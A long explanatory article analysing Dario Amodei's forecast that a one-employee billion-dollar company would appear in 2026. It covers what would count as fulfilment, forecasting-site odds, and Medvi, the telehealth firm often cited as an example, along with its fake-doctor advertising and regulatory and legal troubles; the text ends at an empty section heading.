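# Dario Amodei's prediction of a one-employee billion-dollar company in 2026

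## What Amodei said, and who had said it before

A one-employee billion-dollar company would be worth at least $1 billion and employ only one person, usually the founder. The idea became popular in 2023 and 2024 among technology executives and investors, who argued that AI could do the work that growing companies had always had to hire people to do. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the first such company would appear in 2026.

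Investors call a private company valued at $1 billion or more a unicorn, which is why many people speak of the "one-person unicorn". A valuation is a price for the whole company, usually calculated from what investors pay for part of it. If they buy a tenth of the shares for $100 million, the company is a unicorn, no matter how little it sells.

The forecast depends on AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. A chatbot can tell a founder what might be wrong with a program, but an agent will look for the fault, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail, while the founder does something else.

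### The exchange on stage

Amodei made his forecast at Code with Claude, Anthropic's first developer conference, in San Francisco on 22 May 2025. Anthropic released two new AI models that day, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Goldman and Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet*, reported that the company presented them as a move from "copilots", which assist a person, to agents that work on the person's behalf. A manager at Rakuten, a shopping rewards company that had tested Opus 4 early, said the model had written code on its own for nearly seven hours.

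Amodei made the forecast near the end of the keynote, during a conversation of about twenty minutes with Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram who was then Anthropic's chief product officer. The quotations here are from a machine-made transcript, Sozai's *Code with Claude Opening Keynote*. Krieger brought up "the 5 to 10 year time horizon", joked that at the speed of AI this probably meant one year, and asked when Amodei thought there would be "the first billion dollar company with one human employee". Amodei answered "2026". Krieger replied "I absolutely buy that", then asked what advice Amodei had for people building with Claude.

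Amodei attached no probability to the year, named no line of business and did not say how to measure the billion. He gave no reasons at that moment, though some appear elsewhere in the conversation. He expected a developer to manage "a fleet of agents", each doing a different job, with people still important for checking quality and getting the details right. He also expected the cost of software to collapse. Companies now write a program only if thousands or millions of people will use it, he said, but if a program cost 20 cents, someone could have one made for a single event.

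When software is cheap to build, a solo founder can make a product that used to need a team, but customers may also be able to make it themselves instead of buying it. Amodei left this open. A few minutes after naming the year, he asked what role would remain for developers, businesses and start-ups, and said "we don't know the answer to any of those questions".

Amodei advised the audience to "be ambitious". He said founders should build something slightly beyond what current models could manage, because a better model would arrive in about three months, and later in two months or one. The audience also heard about a start-up that had failed with every model its founder tried, and began to work only when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Amodei was therefore assuming that models would keep improving quickly through 2026, not that the tools of May 2025 would be enough.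 His one-word answer should be treated with some caution, because he was speaking to people he hoped would buy his company's product.

Krieger's company, Instagram, had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) cites this precedent alongside a more extreme one, the dating website Plenty of Fish. In 2008 the site's only employee was its founder, Markus Frind, and it made $10 million in profit. By the time Frind sold it for $575 million in 2015, it had about 75 employees. Neither company, both built before AI agents, reached $1 billion with only one employee.

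### The press session and the untraced percentage

Creator Economy's *Claude 4 and 10 Takeaways from Anthropic's First AI Summit*, a newsletter account by someone who attended, gives a second version of the forecast, from a private press session at the same event: "I predict we'll see a billion dollar company with 1 employee in 2026". The same advice to be ambitious and the same remark about the next model follow. This is so close to the exchange on stage that the writer may have moved the stage answer into the press session and tidied it, though Amodei may also have repeated himself. Both versions give the same year, but the stage version is safer to quote.

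Many retellings add that Amodei was 70 to 80 percent confident. Meaning in the Age of AI's *The Billion-Dollar Employee* says he gave this figure at Code with Claude and named three likely fields: proprietary trading (a firm investing its own money), developer tools and automated customer service. The essay gives no source for these claims and includes a "composite portrait" of an invented investor. traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, a much more careful account of a later event, repeats the percentage in an editor's note and says he gave it in the conversation with Krieger.

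The transcript of that conversation contains neither the percentage nor the three fields. Both could come from the press session, but the only percentages that Creator Economy reports from it are about software. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within ten months and said it already wrote 70%. The 70 to 80 percent confidence and the three fields are widely repeated but untraced, so neither is a sound basis for judging Amodei's calibration.

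Retellings have also changed the timing of the prediction. Asked on stage when the first such company would exist, Amodei answered "2026", without "could" or "by". That is a strong claim, because it fails if no such company exists by the end of the year, and strictly speaking it would also have failed if one had appeared in 2025. Within weeks, Fast Company Middle East had softened it to a company that "could emerge as soon as 2026", which is almost impossible to get wrong. One of the captions at Meaning in the Age of AI has "by 2026", which changes the deadline, since a strict reader would take it to mean before the year began.

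### Altman's betting pool and other forecasts

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar prediction before Amodei did. He told Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, that he and his friends who ran technology companies had a betting pool on the first year there would be a "one-person billion-dollar company". He said such a company would have been "unimaginable without AI and now will happen". Confino published the remark in February 2024 but places the interview at "a September conference", which would date it to 2023.

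Altman was as certain as Amodei that the company would come, and he made AI a condition of it. What he did not do, in the remarks that Confino quotes, was name a year. Amodei's answer is easier to test for that reason. (Altman has since claimed to have won the bet, over Medvi, the company that people most often say fulfilled the prediction.)

Investors whom Confino interviewed were about as confident. James Currier, a partner at the venture capital firm NFX, said he knew few people who doubted that the one-person unicorn would come. But he preferred a company of three, and had argued for it in a blog post the previous July. In his version, a founder with unusual vision works with a "numbers person" and a "words person". Part of his reason was that people who work entirely alone get lonely, stop enjoying the work and make bad decisions, which better AI models would not obviously fix.

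Currier also thought that the tools of early 2024 were already good enough and that founders only had to learn how to use them: "the technology is waiting for us". This conflicts with Amodei's advice to founders to count on the next model. If Currier was right, only a suitable founder was missing, and one could have appeared at any time. Some fifteen months later, Amodei and Krieger still spoke of the first such company as being in the future. This is weak evidence against Currier, since a shortage of exceptional founders could also explain the delay.

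Alex Gurevich, a managing director at Javelin Venture Partners, expected the company to make consumer software or sell products directly to customers online, and he doubted that it would sell AI. He thought consumer software suited a solo founder because one person could build it and update it occasionally, then spend most of the remaining effort finding users. Business software suited one person less well, in his view, because corporate customers expect regular service and stronger security. If Amodei did name developer tools as a likely field, he and Gurevich disagreed on this point, since many buyers of such tools are companies.

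Dan Sutera, a co-founder of the website design start-up Muse, thought the lone founder would probably be a salesperson, because closing a deal still needed a human. He also foresaw that some people claiming to run one-person companies would rely on contractors, an early sign of the dispute over who counts as an employee.

The doubts in Confino's article come mainly from Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University who studies trust in AI systems. Dhar doubted that founders would let AI handle tasks where a mistake could ruin the company, such as reading a contract with a major client or an investor's terms, even if it could do them. A more capable model would resolve this concern only if it were also reliable enough for founders to risk not checking its work. This matters a good deal in a one-employee company, because the founder has to do everything that isn't delegated to AI.

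The Creator Economy newsletter's writer, who had just heard Amodei's case, was unsure about a one-person billion-dollar company but expected "many one-person million dollar companies". The smaller forecast is much easier to believe, and it needs most of the same technology. But a billion-dollar company would also require one person to find customers, win investors' trust and fend off competitors on a much larger scale, and Amodei had said very little about whether one person could do that.

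### The forecast restated in May 2026

Amodei returned to the subject on 6 May 2026, at the second Code with Claude in San Francisco. Ami Vora, who had replaced Krieger as chief product officer, interviewed him on stage with his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Anthropic put the recording online as *A conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026). The event differed in character from the launch a year before. The programmer Simon Willison, who live-blogged it (Willison (2026), in *Live blog*), took its theme to be getting the most out of existing models.

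Amodei reminded the audience of Krieger's question and his own answer, then reported on progress. daax-dev's *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026), a page of notes on the recording, quotes him as saying that there had been two-person companies worth $1 billion "built with AI", and "like one person that's worth several hundred million". He called the seven months left in 2026 "an eternity on the exponential". The page's summary merges the two claims into two-person companies worth hundreds of millions, so the quotation is more reliable.

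Amodei was thinking about exponential growth because Anthropic was growing exponentially. InfoQ (2026) reported that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that its revenue and usage in the first quarter had grown at an annualised rate of 80 times. Much can change in a few months at that pace, but Anthropic's sales are weak evidence that any of its customers will reach a billion dollars with one employee.

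Amodei named none of the companies. As traeai pointed out, this means nobody can check the two-person claim, and the same is true of the one-person claim. His remarks do show that on 6 May 2026 he did not regard the forecast as fulfilled. They were also softer than his answer the year before, because he said there was still plenty of time rather than repeating that it would happen. Eastern Eye wrote that the company "could emerge" before the end of 2026, and CEO Interviews wrote that 2026 "could see" it. This cautious wording matches his 2026 remarks better than his 2025 answer.

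This time he said more about why it might happen. According to traeai, the prospect appealed to him more for its reach than for the savings on wages, because one person with an idea, or a very small team, could command resources that once took a company years to build. In this account, models had first helped people write code, then helped them treat software engineering as a single task, and were now starting to do the same for whole business units.

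In the same talk, Amodei repeatedly cited Amdahl's law in another context, but it also gives a reason to doubt his prediction. The law is a 1967 formula from computing for the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For example, if writing code is half of a firm's work and agents make it a hundred times faster, the firm as a whole becomes slightly less than twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Amodei's examples of that other half were security, verification, code review and design quality. These improve more slowly because no automatic test can settle whether the work is good, and Anthropic was training models to get better at them. A large firm can divide such work among many people, but the founder of a one-employee company has to do it alone unless the agents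 can do it too.

Perhaps for this reason, Amodei was more excited about AI helping groups than about the solo founder. Asked which development he looked forward to over the next six months, he chose AI "thinking at the level of the organization rather than just one person". He meant agents that would work inside a group of people and multiply what the group could do. In traeai's paraphrase, he also suggested that the bet on a one-person company might understate the change, and that a team using AI to do what had once taken hundreds or thousands of people was more likely.

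## What would count as a one-employee billion-dollar company

Amodei gave no resolution criteria, the rules set in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. Almost every word of Krieger's question can be read in more than one way. Under the loosest reading, a fraudulent company with no customers qualified in 2014, while under the strictest, paying a lawyer may be enough to disqualify a founder.

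### A billion dollars

The usual measure is the valuation that investors set, which is the money they put in divided by the share of the company they receive. If investors put in $50 million for 5% of a company, its valuation is $50 million ÷ 0.05 = $1 billion. That includes the new cash, so the investors judged the business to be worth $950 million without it. They have paid only $50 million, and the valuation assumes that the rest of the company is worth the same per share.

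Altman clearly meant valuation. Every's *The One-person Billion-dollar Company* (2024) includes the longer version of his remark, in which he predicted "10-person companies with billion-dollar valuations" before mentioning the one-person company. Krieger didn't say "valuation", but at a technology conference a "billion dollar company" usually means a private startup valued at $1 billion or more.

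The publication Every considered valuation too easy a test, joking that Altman could raise money at a $1 billion valuation by tweeting that he had an idea for an AI company. It proposed instead a test of $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which is income from subscriptions and similar continuing contracts. Investors might value a fast-growing company at ten times that revenue, or $1 billion. This is a good test of whether a company deserves a $1 billion valuation, but it can't show that anyone has valued the company at that price.

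Every was right to be suspicious, because some start-ups now sell the same shares at two prices. Temkin's *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices* gives the example of Aaru, which does market research with simulated customers. Its lead investor, Redpoint, put in most of its money at a valuation of $450 million and a smaller part at $1 billion, which let Aaru call itself a unicorn. Suppose, with invented amounts, that an investor pays $40 million at the lower valuation and $10 million at the higher. It gets about 8.9% of the company for the first payment and 1% for the second. Paying $50 million for 9.9% values the company at about $506 million.

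Such deals are not rare. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* reports that Starcloud, which plans data centres in space, announced a $1.1 billion valuation in March 2026, days after selling the first part of the round at a valuation of $250 million. Weston Moyer, an investor at MVP Ventures, said about a quarter of the deals he had recently seen had two valuations. A solo founder who wanted to be the first to reach $1 billion would have an obvious reason to arrange such a deal.

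A sale is better evidence of a company's value, because the buyer takes the whole company, but the price can change if the buyer pays partly in shares. Facebook offered $300 million in cash and about 23 million of its own shares for Instagram, the most famous billion-dollar sale by a small team. The shares then lost value, and The Next Web put the final cost at $715 million. Instagram would therefore miss the billion-dollar mark if the final cost is the measure.

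A public company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. This measure is usually reliable when many people trade the shares, but it failed badly for Cynk Technology, which supposedly ran a social network. Financial Advisor reported on 10 July 2014 that Cynk had one employee, no revenue, no assets and a market value above $6 billion. Its shares had risen from 6 cents in mid-May to $21.95 that day. Traders had exchanged about 359,000 shares, worth at most $7.9 million, so very little trading produced that valuation.

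The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), suspended trading the next day, and by 28 July the price was 60 cents. The SEC (2015) alleged that a Canadian, Philip Kueber, had secretly controlled most of the shares through sham chief executives and stand-in shareholders. A court entered a final judgment against Kueber, with his consent, in October 2018 (SEC, *Court Enters Final Judgment in Microcap Fraud Case Involving Shares of Cynk*, 2018). A sensible test should therefore require a real business as well as a market price.

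Annual revenue of $1 billion would be much harder for one person to reach than a valuation of $1 billion, but a company with that much revenue isn't necessarily worth $1 billion. A shop that sells $1 billion of goods a year at a 2% profit margin makes $20 million in profit, and a buyer might pay far less than $1 billion for it. People who call Medvi a billion-dollar company have often confused revenue with valuation.

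Projected revenue is even weaker evidence, because turning it into a valuation requires guessing both future sales and the multiple of sales that investors will pay. A company with $100 million in sales, valued at ten times sales, would be worth $1 billion. If sales reach half that and investors pay five times sales, it would be worth $250 million. A founder's own estimate of the company's worth is also weak evidence, because nobody has risked money on it and the founder gains from a high number.

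### One human employee

Krieger asked about "one human employee", which most naturally means the founder but could also describe a founder who takes no salary and hires one person, or two unpaid co-founders with an assistant. Confino described Altman's version as a founder reaching the valuation without hiring anybody, which rules out both of those cases. It makes more sense to count everyone who works inside the company, including founders, paid or not.

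That is still in effect a payroll test, because it ignores people who work for the company from outside. Anyone with access to the company's records can check it. But it would also count a holding company, which exists to own other firms or investments, if it had $1 billion in property, no debts and a single director on the payroll. Such a company has nothing to do with what Krieger was asking.

Real companies come very close to this. Blackstone Mortgage Trust, a holding company on the New York Stock Exchange, lends money against offices and other commercial property. At the end of 2025 it had 131 loans with a total balance of $18.2 billion. Blackstone Mortgage Trust's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026) states, "We do not have any employees." Outside shareholders' stock was worth about $3.2 billion in June 2025, and Google Finance's *Blackstone Mortgage Trust Inc* still showed no employees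 and a market value of $2.83 billion on 21 July 2026. If the trust hired one person at that value, it would be a one-employee billion-dollar company. It pays a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone to run it and supply its executives and other staff. Blackstone's property lending division has 176 professionals.

The alternative is a total-labour test, which counts all the human work the business depends on, whoever employs the people. It excludes the trust, an online clinic whose doctors belong to an outside medical group, and a shop that pays an agency to answer its customers. Every took roughly this view of some friends' software companies, which took in $1 million to $10 million a year with no full-time employees. The owners used part-time contract developers, which Every thought broke the spirit of the idea. Sutera was a little more forgiving. He told Confino he would put "an asterisk"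 next to a founder who reached $1 billion with contractors, and keep the prize for a "true one-man shop".

It is hard to decide whose work should count. Ben Broca is the only employee of Polsia, which sells AI that builds and runs companies for its customers. He told Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, that he relies on a "virtual team", including a lawyer at a law firm and infrastructure staff at a company that serves AI agents. Almost every software founder also uses open-source code written by volunteers, rented servers, and AI models built by large companies. If all this labour counts, no company will ever have only one worker, however good AI becomes.

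The question *What will be the first one-person company to reach a $1 billion valuation?*, on the prediction site Manifold, offers a reasonable compromise. A company fails if it uses contractors as a substitute for employees, but it may use them "in the typical sense". The question's author decides each case. One possible test is whether outsiders do continuing work for the company that it would otherwise have to hire people to do. By that test, forty agency workers who answer one company's calls all week are effectively employees. A law firm that gives a founder a few hours a month is an ordinary supplier, since companies with thousands of staff use law firms too.

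On this approach, an online clinic's doctors count because the clinic would have no treatment to sell without them, but volunteers who wrote general-purpose code years ago don't. Whether Polsia's virtual team counts depends on how much of the team's time Polsia takes up, which Garfinkle's article doesn't give.

With open source, one person can also make something very valuable that isn't a company. A commenter on Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* suggested Yearn Finance, a cryptocurrency project. The commenter said that Andre Cronje had developed and launched it alone and that it had reached a market value of $3 billion in 2021. But that was the value of its digital tokens, not of shares in a company, so Yearn Finance wouldn't count as the billion-dollar company Krieger asked about.

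The company must also have only one employee at the time it is worth $1 billion. Plenty of Fish had only one early on, but it had dozens by the time Frind sold it, so it would not have qualified even at a price of $1 billion. A lenient rule would count employees on the day the company reaches $1 billion, though a founder could then qualify by dismissing everyone the week before. A strict rule would require that the company had never employed anyone else, which would disqualify a founder who once had an assistant for a month. Hiring afterwards should not matter under either rule, since new investors may well expect it.

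### "First", "2026" and the part played by AI

Cynk also complicates the word "first". If it counts, the forecast was already wrong when Amodei made it in May 2025, because the first such company had appeared almost eleven years earlier. Applying the same tests to old and new companies resolves the problem. Cynk fails them because it had no real business, so a later company could still be the first.

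For Amodei's prediction to come true, the company must reach a value of $1 billion in 2026, though it could have started earlier, such as in 2023. A company worth $900 million on 31 December would not count, even if it were discussing a larger investment. Private companies often announce investments well after completing them, so any verdict at the end of 2026 has to allow for late announcements. If a solo founder closed a round at $1 billion in December 2026 and announced it in March 2027, Amodei would have been right. A late announcement could also count against him if it showed that a company had already passed $1 billion in 2025.

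Altman made AI a condition. Krieger's question did not, but the context suggests that the condition was implied. He was speaking at an AI company's conference, and he probably specified "human" because he was thinking of AI systems as the other workers. Amodei's progress report in May 2026 was also about companies "built with AI".

How much AI must contribute is harder to settle. Frind ran Plenty of Fish alone before AI agents existed, so a small payroll doesn't prove that AI replaced anyone. The question is whether the founder would have needed staff without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but a founder can show which jobs the agents do, how often a person has to step in, and what similar companies employ people for.

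### Odds on forecasting sites

Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025) opened on 14 July 2025, less than two months after Amodei's forecast, and covers the period before 2030. On 5 November 2025, the probability was 6%, based on 60 forecasters. Since 2026 is only part of that period, a consistent forecaster at 6% would have given 2026 at most 6%. This differs sharply from Amodei's unqualified prediction of 2026, but the 6% figure is more than a year old, and AI agents have improved a great deal since.

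Manifold's question about which company will be the first to qualify allows a valuation from a funding round, a stock market price, or a price on a secondary market, where shareholders in private companies sell to one another. The question was unresolved on 22 June 2026, with "Other" at 75%, but only two people had traded, so that percentage is weak evidence.

The Manifold question with a 2040 deadline is much stricter. The founder must be the only person the company has ever had on its full-time payroll, the company may not outsource core activities, and its shares must trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders gave this 37% on 12 April 2025, before Amodei spoke. That is six times the Metaculus figure despite the stricter criteria, and the ten extra years may not explain all of the gap. Some traders probably bet on the question's title without considering its detailed criteria. For example,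 the exchange requires listed companies to have independent directors, so a qualifying company would still need several people on its board.

### Three readings

The middle reading in the table is probably closest to what Krieger and Amodei meant. It uses investors' measure of value, and it excludes holding companies but allows a founder to have a lawyer. Under all three readings, the company must be a real business, projections and founders' own estimates don't count, and proof can arrive after the year has ended.

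| Term | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | A completed sale, a stock market value, or a funding round with an average price that implies $1 billion | The same, but a round's headline valuation is enough | Any of these, or $1 billion of actual revenue in a year |
| One employee | The founder alone since the company began, with no outsiders doing core work | The founder alone on the day, with outsiders only as ordinary suppliers | One person on the payroll on the day, with any amount of outside labour |
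| First, in 2026 | Reaches the mark in 2026, and no earlier company passed these tests | The same | Reaches the mark in 2026, even if another company did so earlier |
| Role of AI | AI agents do most of the work that staff would have done | The founder would have needed staff without AI | None required |

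## Medvi, the company most often said to have fulfilled the prediction

Medvi sells weight-loss drugs and other medicines online. It became the usual example of an AI-built billion-dollar company on 2 April 2026, when the New York Times profiled its founder, the Los Angeles entrepreneur Matthew Gallagher. The Times reported that he started Medvi with $20,000 in September 2024, had sales of $401 million in 2025, and projected $1.8 billion for 2026. Medvi's two full-time employees were Gallagher and his younger brother Elliot. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, notes that the Times had access to Medvi's accounts to check its revenue and profits. This makes the 2025 figures fairly credible, but the $1.8 billion was a forecast made with nine months of the year left.

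Altman told the Times by email that he had won the bet with his friends. He also said he would "like to meet the guy", according to Harrison Dupré's article *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy AI Startup* on the technology news site Futurism. But Altman had described a bet on a one-person company with a billion-dollar valuation. Medvi had two employees and no valuation, so he hadn't won on those terms, though he and his friends may have agreed on looser ones.

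### How Medvi works

Medvi is best known for selling GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic and Wegovy. These drugs reduce appetite by imitating a gut hormone. Medvi's versions are compounded, meaning a pharmacy mixes the drug itself instead of supplying the manufacturer's approved product.

A typical sale starts with an advertisement, often on Facebook. The customer clicks through to Medvi's website and enters medical details. A clinician working with OpenLoop Health, a telehealth company in Iowa, reviews them and decides whether to prescribe. If the clinician prescribes a drug, a pharmacy prepares and ships it. Gallagher told the Times that OpenLoop and another firm, CareValidate, handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Medvi handled the marketing, customer recruitment and website itself, as EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer*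 explains.

AI did much of Medvi's own work. Gallagher used the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the image generator Midjourney and the video generator Runway. According to the Times, AI tools wrote code and website copy, produced advertisements and dealt with customers. Most start-ups would have hired people for those jobs, so AI probably allowed Gallagher to keep a smaller staff. But Buntz reports that Medvi also used contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies.

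Medvi got some of its business ready-made from OpenLoop. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026), a guide to the court filings about Medvi, describes an OpenLoop marketing guide that offers new partners page layouts, marketing plans, prescribing, pharmacy services and payment systems. One lawsuit lists Medvi alongside twelve other online shops that sold through OpenLoop. A small team could probably have opened such a shop without much AI. Medvi seems to have been the largest of these shops. A great deal of paid marketing helped it grow faster than the others, and AI may have helped too.

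Much of that marketing came from affiliates, outside marketers who earn a fee for each customer they bring in. One affiliate, a Canadian firm called The Offer, signed a contract with Medvi in September 2024, the month Medvi started. The Offer later sued over unpaid invoices and told the court that it had brought Medvi "tens of millions of dollars" in revenue a month. Medvi's sales in 2025 averaged about $33 million a month, so even $20 million from The Offer would have been about 60% of that. The Offer had a reason to exaggerate, since it was suing for its commissions. Gallagher told Business Insider in April 2026 that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising went through affiliates, but by then Medvi had stopped working with The Offer.

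Medvi's costs also suggest how much it bought from outside. AllMind's *Medvi, the AI-powered telehealth company, is fueled by ads from doctors*, a summary of Business Insider's investigation, puts Medvi's 2025 profit at $65 million, or 16.2% of sales. The other $336 million went on costs. Two salaries can't have been much of that, so Medvi must have spent nearly all of it on advertising, drugs and other firms' services. As an illustration with invented figures, if a tenth of the money paid outside workers $100,000 a year each, it would cover the equivalent of 336 full-time workers. Hims & Hers, a publicly traded rival, has 2,442 employees. Medvi has two, and much of the difference is probably because other firms employ the people who do its work, rather than because the work requires fewer people.

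### Two employees and no valuation

Medvi fails the employee test under the strict, middle and loose readings because Elliot Gallagher is on the payroll. His brother hired him in April 2025. Medvi may have had only one employee for about seven months before that, but there is no sign that anyone valued it at $1 billion then. Its reliance on outside doctors also disqualifies it under the strict and middle readings. Medvi could still qualify under the loose reading, which accepts revenue, if its sales passed $1 billion in 2026 and Elliot left the payroll before the end of the year.

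The $1.8 billion is Gallagher's projection of a year's sales, but it is often mistaken for a valuation. Pharma Now's *Medvi's GLP-1 Model Exposes Compounding Enforcement Gaps* (2026) calls Medvi "valued at $1.8 billion", and the Times encouraged the mistake by asking, "A $1.8 billion company with just two employees?" Keeler describes Gallagher as the sole owner, so no investor had bought a stake that could set a price for the company.

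Medvi might still be worth $1 billion to a buyer. That price would be about 15 times its 2025 profit, or 2.5 times its 2025 sales, which is a quarter of the sales multiple that Every suggested for a fast-growing subscription business. If Medvi reached $1.8 billion in annual sales at the same profit margin, it would make about $292 million a year, and a buyer would recover the price in less than three and a half years if the profits lasted.

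Medvi's business might not last, because it depends on an exception in US drug law. Pharmacies generally can't copy an approved drug, but they can in some circumstances, including a shortage. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), declared the shortage of tirzepatide injections over in December 2024 and that of semaglutide injections over in February 2025. Tirzepatide is the active ingredient in Zepbound, and semaglutide is the active ingredient in Wegovy. Many sellers then turned to "personalised" versions with added ingredients such as vitamin B12. On 1 April 2026, the day before the Times profile, the FDA said that these could still count as copies unless the prescriber recorded why the difference mattered for the patient.

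A buyer would also worry about competition, since any rival can use the same doctors and pharmacies. Remedy Meds, a direct competitor, already sells through OpenLoop, and in August 2025 it bought The Offer's business. According to Keeler, the purchase gave Remedy Meds nearly a year of data on how Medvi found its customers. A valuation of $1 billion is therefore possible but far from certain.

### Invented doctors and altered photographs

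Futurism had investigated Medvi in May 2025, almost a year before the profile. Harrison Dupré reports that Medvi's website showed "before and after" pictures of supposed patients, and that Futurism traced several of the pictures to older articles about other people. The pictures of "Michael P", who had supposedly lost 48 pounds with Medvi's help, were of a Reddit user who had lost weight in the mid-2010s after giving up alcohol. Someone had changed his face, apparently with AI. Tzvi Doron, a doctor listed on the site, told Futurism that he had nothing to do with Medvi and wanted the company to remove him from the site.

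Gallagher acknowledged to the Times that Medvi's first website had used AI-generated models and other people's weight-loss pictures with the faces changed. The Times said he had since replaced them with pictures of real customers. But an archived version of the site from March 2026 paired the same customer names with pictures of different people, including a woman whose fingers merged into her phone. This is strong evidence that at least some of the replacements were fake too.

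The invented doctors appeared mostly in ads. On 3 April 2026 Buntz searched Meta's public ad library and found more than 5,000 active ads mentioning Medvi. Many ran under the names of doctors who didn't seem to exist. "Dr. Robert Whitworth" gave an address in Montana that Buntz couldn't match to a real place, and another ad came from "Professor Albust Dongledore". Business Insider linked one supposed doctor's page to an Angolan phone number and another to a clothing shop in the Republic of Congo. Moneywise repeats an allegation that more than 800 Facebook accounts for fake doctors advertised Medvi's drugs. After Business Insider contacted Gallagher, the number of active ads fell to about 2,800.

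Gallagher blamed affiliates. He told Business Insider that Medvi's policy was either to disclose when an actor or AI was playing a doctor or not to use such portrayals at all, and that it tried to take down affiliates' ads that broke this rule. In a statement on 8 April, Medvi said it had only "recently become aware" of the ads and now prohibited them. This is hard to reconcile with Gallagher's posts from 3 April, in which he mocked critics and compared the invented doctors to stock photographs. Medvi's website also had a notice that people in its ads "may be actors or AI portraying doctors".

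It isn't clear who placed each ad, so Gallagher may be right that affiliates made most of the worst ones. But Medvi chose a way of selling that two people could hardly supervise. Spending five minutes checking each of the 5,000 ads would have taken one of the brothers more than ten working weeks. AI tools and affiliates can produce ads much faster than such a small staff can check them.

### The FDA letter

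On 20 February 2026, six weeks before the profile, the FDA sent Medvi a warning letter about its marketing. The agency objected to wording and pictures on the website medvi.io that suggested Medvi made the drugs itself, and to claims such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®", which it said falsely implied FDA approval. It threatened to seize products or seek a court order if the violations continued. *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies*, by Moon, Alkire and Close, lists Medvi among the recipients, so the FDA hadn't singled Medvi out. The letter set out the agency's view of the law, but no court had ruled on it.

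Gallagher replied that "MEDVi has never received a letter from the FDA". He said that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate and contained outdated text, that the affiliate had taken the material down, and that Medvi's real address was medvi.org. According to Moneywise, he also claimed that the affiliate had used Medvi's name without permission.

The evidence is mostly against him. Buntz found that the FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" at a Medvi email address. Harrison Dupré adds in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that medvi.io had no notice about affiliates when Futurism first looked at it in 2025, and that it sent customers to an address at medvi.org for help. When the FDA examined medvi.io in December 2025, the medvi.org homepage showed the same Medvi-branded bottles. An affiliate may have taken over medvi.io at some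 point, but Medvi didn't answer when Futurism asked which affiliate and when.

### The lawsuits

The cases over unsolicited messages were at an early stage when Keeler described them in April 2026, and no court had found that Medvi broke the law. Jona Siuksta sued in Florida in May 2025 over text messages to a number on the national Do Not Call list. Medvi didn't respond to the suit, but Siuksta dropped it without asking for a default judgment, which may mean they settled. Later that year, Kymberly Starling filed a similar case in California, alleging that Medvi had hired an unidentified firm to send the texts. Medvi denied sending unlawful texts or knowing who the firm was.

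The case with the most money at stake is probably *James v. Medvi*, which Dallas James filed in California on 20 March 2026. He alleges that Medvi pays affiliates who send spam with false sender details. His example email gave the postal address "123 Wellness Blvd, Healthtown, USA". James claims $1,000 for each unlawful email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. If he proved one unlawful email per person, Medvi would owe at least $100 million, more than its profit for 2025.

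In its dispute with The Offer, Medvi had refused to pay two invoices from September 2025, worth about $1.06 million together. Gallagher told the court under oath that Medvi "has the funds to pay the due balance but chooses not to". In early March 2026, a judge granted orders that let The Offer secure the full amount against the assets of both Medvi and Gallagher, who had personally guaranteed the company's payments. Such orders protect a creditor before trial but don't settle the dispute.

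In another case, a customer who had bought tirzepatide tablets through Medvi sued OpenLoop and a pharmacy, but not Medvi. The complaint describes the tablets as having "no demonstrated mechanism of absorption or efficacy". In its defence, OpenLoop stressed that Medvi was a separate business that controlled the website and the messages to customers. Medvi and OpenLoop, its main supplier, were thus each presenting the other as responsible for an important part of the business.

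### What happened after the profile

Critics attacked the Times for leaving most of this out. Techdirt dismissed most of the story as "utter nonsense" in *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The back story behind the first "$1.8 Billion" dollar "AI Company"* that AI wasn't the only reason for Medvi's growth. About a week after publication, the Times added the FDA letter and the spam case to the article. Its editors wrote in a note, "Our piece should have included that information", which Harrison Dupré quotes in *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*. The note didn't withdraw the sales figures.

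Regulators kept up the pressure on Medvi's industry. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that the FDA sent 25 more warning letters to telehealth companies in June. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued Hims & Hers, alleging that it had shared patients' health data with advertisers and misled customers. The company called the claims "baseless", according to *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* (Hughes, 2026). Hims & Hers has a large staff, so evidently Medvi's problems can't all come from having only two employees. The FDA's crackdown was still under way on 17 November, when *'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported on the debate over compounded GLP-1 drugs.

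As of 5 December 2026, there appeared to be no public figure for Medvi's actual 2026 sales, and no report of an outside investment, a sale of the company or a change in its staff. The outcomes of the Starling and James cases were also unclear. To reach even $1 billion in revenue in 2026, Medvi would have to average about $83 million a month, two and a half times its 2025 monthly average.

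## Other candidates, and how much of a company AI agents can run

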